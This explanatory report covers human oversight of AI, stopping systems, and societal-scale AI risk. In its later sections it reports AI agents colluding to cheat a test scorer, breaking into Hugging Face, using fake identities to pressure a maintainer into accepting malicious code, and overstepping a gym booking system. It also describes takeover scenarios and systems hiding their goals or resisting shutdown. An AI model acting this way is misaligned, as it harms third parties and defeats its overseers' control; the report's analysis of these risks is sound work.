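The test doesn't require an enormous number of cases. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate of *d* is 60 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 74 per cent. With 200 planted errors, the range narrows to about 53 to 67 per cent. To estimate an *f* of 3 per cent to within one and a half percentage points, the bank needs about 500 correct cases.

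The choice of planted errors matters more than their number. Obvious errors will make reviewers look better than they are. So will frequent ones, because people search harder when they keep finding errors. The best source is the system's own past mistakes, planted at close to their natural rate. This makes testing slow, since a reviewer who sees one planted error in every 100 files must read 5,000 files to see 50. Pooling results across reviewers saves time but may hide a reviewer who catches nothing.

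### What a compliance test should require

Regulators could use a checklist or an empirical test to check whether a deployer meets Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether the overseer has been trained and warned about automation bias, and whether a stop button exists. An empirical test would measure whether overseers detect wrong outputs and override them correctly.

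The checklist takes little effort, but a deployer can pass it with reviewers who catch almost no errors. Empirical tests need experts to design and interpret them, and their results may not transfer from one workplace to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. Some questions have no agreed right answer to test against. A tester can check whether reviewers notice a wrong income figure planted in a loan file, but people disagree about what makes a shortlist of job candidates fair.

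Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, using a test when the checklist gives no clear result. That condition seems too weak, because ineffective oversight can still produce a clear checklist result. It would be better to require empirical tests wherever errors are serious and the right answer is known, and to rely on checklists for the rest. Small companies could share the expense if the developer supplied a standard set of planted errors, although each deployer would still have to test its own staff.

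Regulators also have to decide how well reviewers must perform. Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, a company could defend almost any arrangement after the fact. A single minimum catch rate would be a poor standard, since reviewers could meet it by rejecting more outputs, including correct ones. A regulator could instead require the deployer to publish *d* and *f* and to show that, at those rates, adding reviewers produces better results than using the software alone.

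### Utah's staged approach to prescribing

A deployer cannot know a system's error rate before using it. Utah's solution is to start with close human review and relax it in stages. In October 2026, the state let an AI from Nolla Health issue initial prescriptions for topical acne treatments in a one-year pilot (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot with three stages of physician review. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards. From then on, they check a weekly sample, so most patients receive a prescription that no doctor has seen.

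The state can use the early stages to estimate how high the rate of serious errors might be. If the true rate is *q*, the chance of seeing none in *n* patients is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With a rate of 3 per cent and 100 patients, that chance is about 5 per cent. So if the first 100 prescriptions contain no serious error, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 500 patients without a serious error, it could still be about 0.6 per cent. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases.

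An error rate of 0.6 per cent would mean 300 serious errors among 50,000 patients. The calculation also assumes that physicians notice every serious error. If they catch only 60 per cent, the upper limits rise to about 5 per cent after 100 patients and 1 per cent after 500. The first 500 patients may also differ from later ones, and a major update to the AI would make the earlier results much less informative.

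These limits may be tolerable for acne creams, which makes such creams a good place to start, but they would be alarming for drugs that can easily kill. Utah's other pilots use larger numbers. In an earlier one, which lets an AI renew existing prescriptions, a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10 per cent at random after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting each class separately makes sense because a good record with one kind of drug is little evidence of how the AI will perform with another.

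Another pilot sets a standard the AI must meet before moving to the next stage of review. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review the first 250 cases beforehand and must agree with the AI in more than 98 per cent, which allows at most four disagreements. They review the next 1,000 cases afterwards, with a threshold of 99 per cent. Monthly reviews of random samples follow. A fixed threshold makes it harder to explain away disappointing results, although the agreement rate will overstate the AI's accuracy if physicians see its answer before they form their own.

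Once the physicians check only a sample of prescriptions, the sample's size determines how quickly they will notice a problem. Suppose they look at 20 prescriptions a week, and a faulty update raises the rate of serious errors to 5 per cent. Even if they recognise every error they see, they have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one in the first week and an 87 per cent chance by the end of the second. If the rate rises only to 1 per cent, they would need five weeks on average to see a single case, and by then patients would already have used the drugs.

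Another concern is whether overseers are independent. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists both protecting the public and fostering innovation among the office's objectives. The office cannot relax rules for a product on its own, since the agency that regulates the industry must also take part. But in April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the renewal pilot. In reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) cited safeguards such as requiring the AI to refer complex cases to a physician. That safeguard depends on the AI recognising which cases are complex, so reviewers should also sample the cases it did not refer.

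### Stopping a system and keeping the service running

If a sample reveals a serious problem, somebody has to be able to stop the AI. AESIA advises that every high-risk system, whatever its level of autonomy, have a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a business continuity plan for restoring the service it supports. The continuity plan gets less attention than the deactivation mechanism, but it often determines whether anyone is willing to stop the system.

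How to stop a system safely depends on the service it provides. Acne patients can usually wait a week for a doctor. Aircraft cannot pause in mid-air, so many air traffic organisations keep a basic backup system with just enough functions to land every plane safely, as Gaube and colleagues describe. People with automated insulin pumps can switch to manual mode and choose their own doses. A pump that stopped delivering insulin could be as dangerous as one that delivered the wrong amount.

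A bank that switches off its software may not have enough staff to do the work. Suppose the 10,000 loan applications arrive every month, and officers need five minutes to review the software's decision but half an hour to assess an application from scratch. Reviewing takes about five full-time employees, and working without the software takes about 31. If the bank has kept only five, switching off the software leaves more than 8,000 applicants waiting at the end of the first month. The officers may also be out of practice at assessing applications themselves. A manager who suspects a fault will know all this and be tempted to wait for more evidence before switching the software off.

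A partial stop is often easier. The hospital can suspend its AI for one type of finding or one group of patients and keep using it for the rest. A prescribing service can go back to having a physician approve every prescription, if enough physicians are still available. Neither measure undoes what the system has already done, so the service also needs records to find and contact the people affected.

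Deciding in advance when to stop an AI system makes hesitation less likely. A prescribing service might suspend its AI whenever a weekly sample of 20 contains two or more serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors were 0.5 per cent, this rule would cause a false alarm about once in four years. At a rate of 10 per cent, it would trigger a stop in about six weeks out of ten. A stricter rule would catch faults sooner but interrupt the service more often. The right balance depends on how well the service can run without the AI, which the deployer can test by switching the system off for a day while nothing is wrong.

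## How could AI harm a whole society?

Harm to a whole society is often harder to stop than harm from one bank's faulty loan software, which the bank can switch off once it finds the fault. The people who could stop harm to a society may not notice it, or nobody may have the authority to act. An attacker may cause such harm deliberately, or it may result from thousands of decisions that are each sensible but harmful in combination.

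### Six types of societal-scale harm

Critch and Russell classify societal-scale harms with a decision tree. Safety engineers use this method to make sure they have covered every way a system can fail. The tree has five yes-or-no questions about the people who created the AI. Answering "no" identifies the type of harm, and answering "yes" leads to the next question.

| Question about the creators | Type if the answer is "no" | Example |
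|---|---|---|
| Is one group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Trading programs from many firms crash the stock market |
| Did they expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected | A free advice chatbot leads groups of friends to quit their jobs together |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected | An email assistant learns to make its users distrust each other |
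| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | 4. Wilful indifference | A company ignores staff who warn that its profitable software harms users |
| Were they acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponization | A criminal adapts delivery-drone software to carry explosives |
| (All five answers are "yes") | 6. State weaponization | An army uses armed drones for mass killing |

Only the stock market crash has happened. Critch and Russell invented the other examples, and the advice chatbot shows most clearly why checking single outputs may not help. In a six-month trial, users report large benefits and almost never regret using it. The developers then release it to the public, and over half of people in their twenties become regular users. The chatbot often advises them to distance themselves from sources of stress. One person might consider leaving college and then forget about it, but someone whose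 friends have all received the same advice is more likely to leave. The developers missed this effect in the trial because they did not recruit whole groups of friends. A reviewer reading the conversations one by one would probably have found the advice reasonable.

The tree covers simpler algorithms as well as AI, so it can classify Robodebt. The scheme is closest to wilful indifference because one government built it and expected a large effect, and lawyers had warned that its method might be illegal. The tree works less well when somebody misuses another person's invention. The company that wrote the delivery-drone software never intended harm, so answering the tree's questions for the company would lead to one of the earlier types. The example belongs under criminal weaponization only if the criminal who altered the software counts as its creator.

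### Deliberate misuse

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces one way AI could lead to a biological attack. A developer releases an AI tool that helps scientists design biological agents. Someone who wants to kill many people uses the tool to design a dangerous agent, then produces and releases it. The disease spreads faster than health services can contain it. People could attempt such an attack without AI, so the concern is "uplift", meaning that AI makes some steps easier or opens them to more people.

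The 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States killed five people and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the attacker had sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to grow, dry and store highly purified spores, a combination few people have. AI could supply some of that knowledge to people who lack it. An attacker who chose a contagious disease, which anthrax is not, could harm far more people. In 2025, Chin wrote that researchers disagreed about how much language models alone would help such an attacker, but saw a clearer danger in combining them with specialised biological tools.

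Once an attacker has released a pathogen, health officials can only limit the outbreak. The last person who could prevent it might be an employee of a laboratory supplier who recognises a suspicious order. Earlier, an analyst at the AI developer might notice that a user's questions have moved from general biology to producing a pathogen. But if the user runs a downloaded copy of the model, the analyst never sees the questions. Critch and Russell discuss scrambling a program's code so that nobody can remove its safety check, but in 2023 they judged the available methods too inefficient to be practical.

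A cyberattack requires no laboratory, and AI agents could in theory carry out all of it. An attacker could use a capable model to find a flaw in software that many power companies run, enter their networks, wait, and then shut down their control systems on the same winter evening. Hospitals would switch to emergency generators, water pumps would stop, and shops would be unable to take payments. Stuxnet, a computer worm from 2010 that reportedly wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, showed that code can destroy physical equipment.

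A security engineer at the power company may have the last chance to intervene. She has to spot the intruder among normal network traffic before the shutdown, then get permission to disconnect the control systems. Disconnecting them may also interrupt the power supply. If 50 companies have the same flaw, she protects only her own customers unless she can warn the other 49 in time.

### Loss of control over a capable system

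A system could also cause a catastrophe that nobody wanted. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) explains the two ideas behind most arguments that this could happen. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system can combine any level of intelligence with any goal, so a very intelligent system would not necessarily have good goals. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, systems with very different goals would pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help achieve almost any goal.

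The philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has no hatred of people, but they might switch it off, and they use materials that could become paperclips. The route to disaster has roughly four steps:

1. A developer builds a very capable system whose goal differs from what people want.
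2. The system works out that it can pursue this goal better with more computing power and less human interference.
3. It acquires computing power, which makes it more capable, and uses its new abilities to acquire more.
4. It gains enough control over factories, energy or weapons that people can no longer stop it.

The last step is the vaguest, and Chin observes that arguments for a sudden takeover usually do not spell out how it would happen physically. The scenario Chin maps, in which an AI creates bioweapons and builds drones, comes from a work of fiction. Chin's historical comparison is the Chilean coup of 1973. President Salvador Allende's coalition had increased its vote to 44 per cent in March, but the armed forces overthrew him in September and a 17-year dictatorship followed. The coup shows how quickly a government can lose control to a force it nominally commands. It is weaker evidence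 about AI, since Chile's generals already had soldiers and weapons.

A stop button is most reliable while the system runs only on its developer's computers. Once the system has copied itself elsewhere, people may not be able to find every copy. The last person with a good chance of preventing the harm is therefore an executive who can halt training or refuse to release the system. She depends on the staff who test it to discover that its goal is wrong, which the system may have reason to hide. Chin would intervene mostly at an even earlier stage, by halting development when models approach dangerous levels of ability in AI research.

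### Systems that interact or fail together

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the main American stock indices plunged and recovered within half an hour. The fall temporarily erased about $1 trillion in market value. Chin cites an official investigation that traced the crash to one very large order to sell futures contracts, followed by sales from high-frequency trading algorithms, which buy and sell far faster than people can.

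A simplified example shows how one order could have such an effect. Suppose ten firms each run a program that sells shares once the price has fallen by a set amount. The first program sells after a fall of 1 per cent, the second after 2 per cent, and so on up to 10, and each sale lowers the price by another percentage point. One large order that lowers the price by 1 per cent will then set off all ten programs, for a total fall of 11 per cent. Each firm has taken a sensible precaution against losses, and an auditor who examined any one program would find that it worked as designed.

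The 2010 crash had an identifiable trigger, the first order, but the trader who placed it did not control how other firms' algorithms would react. Critch and Russell therefore treat the crash as an example of diffuse responsibility. People reversed the damage afterwards, but to prevent it, an exchange official would have had to see the whole market and halt trading within minutes. People can realistically intervene that quickly only by setting an automatic halt in advance, as with a self-driving car's emergency brake.

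Interaction can also do harm slowly. In another of Critch and Russell's stories, employers use an algorithm to predict whether job applicants will be arrested within a year. They turn away innocent people who resemble past offenders, some of whom can't find work and begin to steal. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people, and the algorithm learns from those arrests. A reviewer who compared its predictions with later arrests would find them accurate. To see the problem, a regulator would need both hiring and arrest records, and would have to notice that people with similar pasts had fared differently because of their scores.

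Systems can also fail together without affecting one another, if they share a flaw. Suppose hundreds of hospitals use diagnostic tools built on the same general-purpose model, and an update makes all the tools miss the same illness. This is a common-cause failure, in which one source causes many failures at once. The engineer who approves the update for the developer has the last chance to prevent the failure, if her tests include that illness. After the release she can still withdraw the update, but she will know to do so only if someone combines reports from hospitals that have each seen just a few missed cases.

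### Concentrated power and weaker democracy

The fourth route is slow accumulation, in which people and institutions hand decisions to AI and gradually lose the ability to take them back. This can damage democracy and the rule of law long before any system is superhuman, because AI only has to be cheap and good enough for a government or company to use it.

A government that wants to silence its opponents has traditionally needed many people to read letters, follow suspects and keep files. Some of them may refuse, leak documents or warn the targets. If software can do most of this work, the government needs far fewer people to cooperate. Kasirzadeh describes a cycle in which citizens resist surveillance and the government responds with more of it. People may also censor themselves merely because they suspect that someone is watching. Kasirzadeh also cites examples from democracies, including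 a phone-hacking campaign against opposition politicians in Greece and the use of Pegasus spyware against civil society in Poland.

Private companies can accumulate power too. Uuk and colleagues found concerns in the literature about companies gaining unchecked power at the expense of public institutions. If ministries, newspapers and rival companies all depend on one company's model, that company can influence what they do by changing the model's price, terms or answers.

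AI could sway an election even if nobody breaks the law. Suppose 10 million people vote, half of them ask the same assistant about the candidates, and its answers lead one in 100 of those users to switch from one party to its only rival. Those 50,000 switches would change the margin by 100,000 votes, or one percentage point, because each takes a vote from one party and gives it to the other. No user would notice anything unusual. In *Collective Societal Risks*, Heidi Lund, an adviser at the Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium, argues that EU rules mainly address illegal content, technical risks and harm to individuals, and are poorly suited to lawful ranking and recommendation systems whose effects build up across a population.

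The rule of law also suffers if the opaque systems that worry Smuha spread through government, because a judge reviewing an official's decision cannot examine the reasons for it. If the judge accepts the system's output because it is usually right, the next official has even less reason to ask for an explanation.

Judges, legislators and election officials can stop these developments only while they are independent and the government still obeys them. A judge would have to learn that a surveillance programme exists, and an election regulator would need data on what an assistant tells millions of voters. An official asked to install the surveillance software can also refuse, if she understands its purpose.

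### Decisive and accumulative existential risk

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. Kasirzadeh argues that most writing on AI and existential risk assumes a "decisive" catastrophe, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. She proposes an alternative, the "accumulative" hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it collapses after an event it could otherwise have survived.

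She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1 per cent of people own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and fake content is so common that rational public debate has become almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, and riots follow. Distrust hampers attempts to restore order, and governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

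The main objection to the accumulative hypothesis is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or preventing its recovery. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent, since economies and supply chains largely recovered from the pandemic. The hypothesis is therefore more convincing about a terrible global crisis than about one that humanity could never overcome.

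In Kasirzadeh's scenario, a grid engineer who blocks the cyberattack prevents that catastrophe, but society remains so fragile that another shock could start a similar one. Officials have a better chance of preventing catastrophe if they act years earlier, but to do so they need to see several trends together. An energy regulator may know about the increase in cyberattacks, an employment ministry about the lost jobs and an election authority about the fake videos. Somebody with information from all three would have to recognise that society was losing its ability to recover. Kasirzadeh calls for monitoring of critical thresholds but does not say where they lie.

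### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that humanity could lose control without a collapse, a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a system that tries to seize power. They call this gradual disempowerment. They observe that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People who can withhold their labour or taxes therefore have some power over these institutions.

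If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, institutions that adopt it will outcompete those that don't and will need people less. Kulveit and colleagues compare these institutions to rentier states, which live off income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. They expect people's loss of influence in one area to cause losses in others. For example, whoever controls an automated economy can pay for culture and political campaigns that favour further automation. Eventually people lose their influence, and the loss becomes effectively irreversible.

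Critch and Russell describe how AI might harm a society through its economy. Companies adopt software that helps managers, and it soon does most of the managers' work. Companies that insist on keeping people in their operations fall behind on price and speed. Fully automated mining, construction, transport and manufacturing companies begin to trade mainly with one another, until they need nothing from anybody else. Prices fall and most people live better, so there is little pressure to intervene. By the time people realise that the companies are using up farmland and drinking water, they depend on those companies for basic needs, and even an orderly shutdown could bring decades of hardship.

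People might lose real power to AI while keeping their formal powers. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes citizens who still vote after real power has moved to automated processes. Each time an institution bypasses human judgement to save money, its staff lose some of the skill and standing they would need to challenge the AI later. Formal and actual power can differ widely, as in Britain, where the tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs but the King does not set the taxes.

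*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost their influence over society's direction and have no realistic way to regain it. Delegating tasks to AI is not disempowerment on its own. A city that lets software control its traffic lights, for example, is not permanently disempowered if the council can replace the software next year.

Critics doubt that everyone could lose power if each AI system does what its owner wants. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the most convincing versions of this scenario depend either on misaligned AI or on a few people gaining power over the rest. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter asks how shareholders would lose the profits of companies they own, and why no politician would win an election by promising to stop the process.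 If these critics are right, the greater danger is that a small group of people will rule using AI systems that obey them.

One reply is that obedient AI may not solve problems that people create together. A participant in the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* imagines several local governments in an arms race, each with a loyal and brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a way out, but they might also race to make irrevocable threats, or judge that any deal could weaken their own side later. The dispute is therefore about whether such problems become easier or harder to solve as all the parties become more intelligent, and the participant is uncertain.

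Laws and property rights may not protect people once AI no longer needs them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that if AI does not care about people, institutions protect them only while the AI would lose more from a conflict, including the loss of human help, than it would gain by taking the resources people need. Suppose people need 10 per cent of the resources, and the AI would lose the equivalent of 3 per cent without human help and another 9 per cent in the conflict itself. It then does better to leave people their share. Once it no longer needs human help, it would lose only 9 per cent by taking that share, so it does better to take it. A more powerful AI could enforce the law, but then people would depend on that AI's goals.

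Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes changes that reinforce each other but largely ignores the people who would resist them. English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Future protesters may include highly skilled professionals who are better able to organise. Resistance makes a smooth loss of human power less likely, but it does not guarantee a good outcome. The Luddites' direct impact was short-lived, and Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict.

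People may not recognise the last chance to prevent gradual disempowerment, because no single decision causes it. Legislators, company directors and heads of public agencies are best placed to act while their organisations can still manage without AI, but they would have to notice that this ability was disappearing. A minister could ask whether the benefits office still has enough trained staff to pay claims for a month with its AI switched off. A competition regulator could track how much automated companies buy from one another and how much they still need from everyone else.

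## How strong is the case that the risk is serious?

A catastrophe can be possible without being likely enough to act on. The argument that AI's risk to society deserves action now has four premises:

1. AI systems have, or will soon have, abilities that could cause harm at scale.
2. Developers cannot guarantee that these systems behave as intended.
3. People use the systems widely and give them growing autonomy.
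4. Competition makes developers less cautious.

The conclusion is that the chance of societal-scale harm is high enough to justify precautions that impose burdens now and may prove unnecessary.

The four premises support this conclusion but do not prove it, because all of them could be true of a technology that never causes a catastrophe. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure of each of the first two premises and 80 per cent sure of each of the others. If the premises are independent, the chance that all four are true is 52 per cent. If she also thinks that catastrophe would follow in 2 per cent of cases where they are all true, her overall estimate of the risk is about 1 per cent. Halving her confidence in one premise lowers this to 0.5 per cent. Someone who agrees with her about every premise but replaces the 2 per cent with 0.02 per cent arrives at 0.01 per cent. Much of the disagreement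 is about how likely catastrophe is if the premises are true, but evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears mostly on the premises themselves.

### Abilities that could do harm at scale

Cryptography provides unusually clear evidence for the first premise, because outsiders can often test an attack by running it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Digital signatures let a computer verify, for example, that a software update comes from the company that wrote the software. The other targets a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how large a safety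 margin the full version has. Neither attack affected any system in use.

The HAWK result is very easy to verify, as the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) explains. The attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can check that it recovers secret keys. The AES result is harder to verify. A computer-checked proof helps, but human experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

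A few algorithms protect most of the world's computers, so an attacker who could forge signatures under a widely used scheme could pass off malicious software as a genuine update in millions of places at once. But the same ability exposed the weakness in HAWK before people depended on it. In the industry letter that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August, the signatories expected more numerous and complicated AI cyberattacks within months, but added that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. A few days later, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The company planned to release Astra broadly but limit its most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first.

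The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. That is weaker evidence than observing a model give such help. Bengio and colleagues also find it difficult to assess how much the need for materials still hinders would-be attackers. The first premise is therefore well supported for cyberattacks and plausible, though less certain, for biological weapons.

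### Systems that depart from their developers' intentions

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, investigated with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They published their results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

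On 8 July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, much of it about ways to cheat the test's automatic scorer. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days, mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

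The agents caused limited harm. They stole data, and Hugging Face alerted the FBI, according to PolitiFact (2026). OpenAI later admitted that it could have reacted sooner, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text. They did not examine related incidents from the agents' training. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major developers, according to The Decoder.

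Later in July something similar happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters to measure the most the models could do. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to pressure its maintainer into approving the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it judged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

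Seventeen of the 19 actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's counts imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth, while the five other models did not misbehave in any of their 44. The nine runs are not independent, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. The one-fifth figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would misbehave elsewhere.

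AISI had also set up some tasks wrongly, which gave the agent reason to think no permitted solution existed. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents acted the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. When AISI published the report, it could not yet tell how far the agent treated its targets as part of a fictional test in its reasoning.

Sceptics object to the word "rogue", which much of the press used for these agents. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that developers had built the agents to find software exploits and placed them in flawed or permissive environments. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said. Machine-learning systems have long found shortcuts that meet a goal as written but defeat its purpose. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026) makes a similar argument, while accepting that AI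 poses risks.

Mitchell is right that both incidents can be explained without an AI that has an agenda of its own, but the second premise doesn't depend on such an AI. OpenAI asked its agents to exploit flaws in test programs, and they attacked another company. If a system can do that merely by pursuing its assigned goal too persistently, developers have one more way to lose track of what it does.

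Mitchell's explanation also fits poorly with a smaller case from Australia, in which nobody had asked the AI assistant to hack anything and no tester had designed the task to be difficult. A customer had asked the assistant to book a sold-out fitness class, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). The assistant altered the gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this, according to an advisory from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency (ASD, 2026). The known harm was that customer's lost place in the queue.

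The three cases establish the second premise about as firmly as anything in this field is established. They are much weaker evidence of how often such behaviour occurs, because investigators looked closely at the cases where something had gone wrong.

### Wide use and growing autonomy

Few people dispute the first half of the third premise. Bengio and colleagues estimated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week by late 2025, although adoption probably remained below 10 per cent in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

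Growing autonomy is harder to establish. Most people still use AI by asking it questions, and a chatbot that gives a bad answer cannot itself remove someone from a waiting list. Axios forecasts that billions of agents will soon be acting for people, but the law firm Mallesons describes adoption so far as mixed, with many organisations experimenting with agents and far fewer using them at scale. Mallesons also says a significant share of these projects will probably be cancelled.

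Slow adoption is less reassuring because both serious incidents came from agents that a developer or a government tester was running internally, with more freedom than the public versions have. AISI concludes that harm may come from capable agents in research settings as well as from deliberate misuse of public models. The third premise is therefore partly irrelevant, since a single organisation can run tens of thousands of agents, as OpenAI did, before any customer has bought one.

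### Competition and caution

Developers have reasons to hurry. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing record-breaking stock market listings in 2026. An expert quoted by the Australian science media site Scimex called economics, geopolitics and governance the "real story" behind the Hugging Face attack, and mentioned a Chinese company, Moonshot, whose new model was said to outperform its American competitors. These incentives don't prove that developers were careless, so supporting the premise also requires cases in which a company took less care than it should have.

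The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may be an example of competition cutting safety testing short. AISI's experts needed six hours to find a general method of getting around the model's safeguards against misuse, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had fixed the problem and that its own external testers had confirmed this, but it released the model before AISI could properly test the final version. The fix may well have worked, but a company with no rivals would have had less reason to release the model before AISI could check.

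There is also evidence on the other side. OpenAI held back part of Astra, Anthropic has delayed the training of its next model, and 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, though most of the commitments in them are voluntary.

AISI's own conduct further complicates the premise. The institute sells nothing and has no competitors, yet it admits that it kept allowing open internet access in these tests and did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved. An organisation's precautions can therefore fall behind rapid progress even without commercial pressure. Competition probably makes this worse, and Bengio and colleagues list pressure to put speed before risk management among the main obstacles to managing AI's risks. But nobody can observe how the same companies would have behaved without rivals, so the fourth premise is the hardest to test.

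### How far experts disagree

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to an official scientific assessment. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. It makes no specific policy recommendations, but it describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

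Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It would require systems able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. These conditions correspond closely to the first three premises. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant areas. The length of task that agents could complete by themselves had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

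They report no consensus on how likely such an outcome is. Some experts find even human extinction plausible. Others consider catastrophic loss of control implausible, because they expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Still others think it likely enough to deserve attention, given how severe the harm would be.

The report draws on evidence published before December 2025, and parts of it quickly became outdated. It found little real-world evidence that groups of agents cause new kinds of failure, and it noted that agents lost track of their progress on longer tasks. Half a year later, 700 agents coordinated an attack over several days. But neither July incident was a loss of control as the report defines it. AISI ended every run within an hour of its security alert, and the activity against Hugging Face fell sharply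 once many of the agents' runs had ended.

Surveys have measured the disagreement, but the best-known ones predate these incidents. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some of them how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5 per cent. They asked others how likely an inability to control AI was to cause the same outcomes, and the median was 10 per cent. The second question covers only some of the cases included in the first, so its probability cannot be higher, and the wording must have influenced the answers. These are impressions from people who know the technology, but expertise in building AI does not make them good at predicting its effects on society.

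People with a record of accurate predictions gave much lower figures. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median "superforecaster" put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. The median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and no one has a track record of predicting extinction. The tournament also ended before the release of ChatGPT.

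### Institutions and resilience

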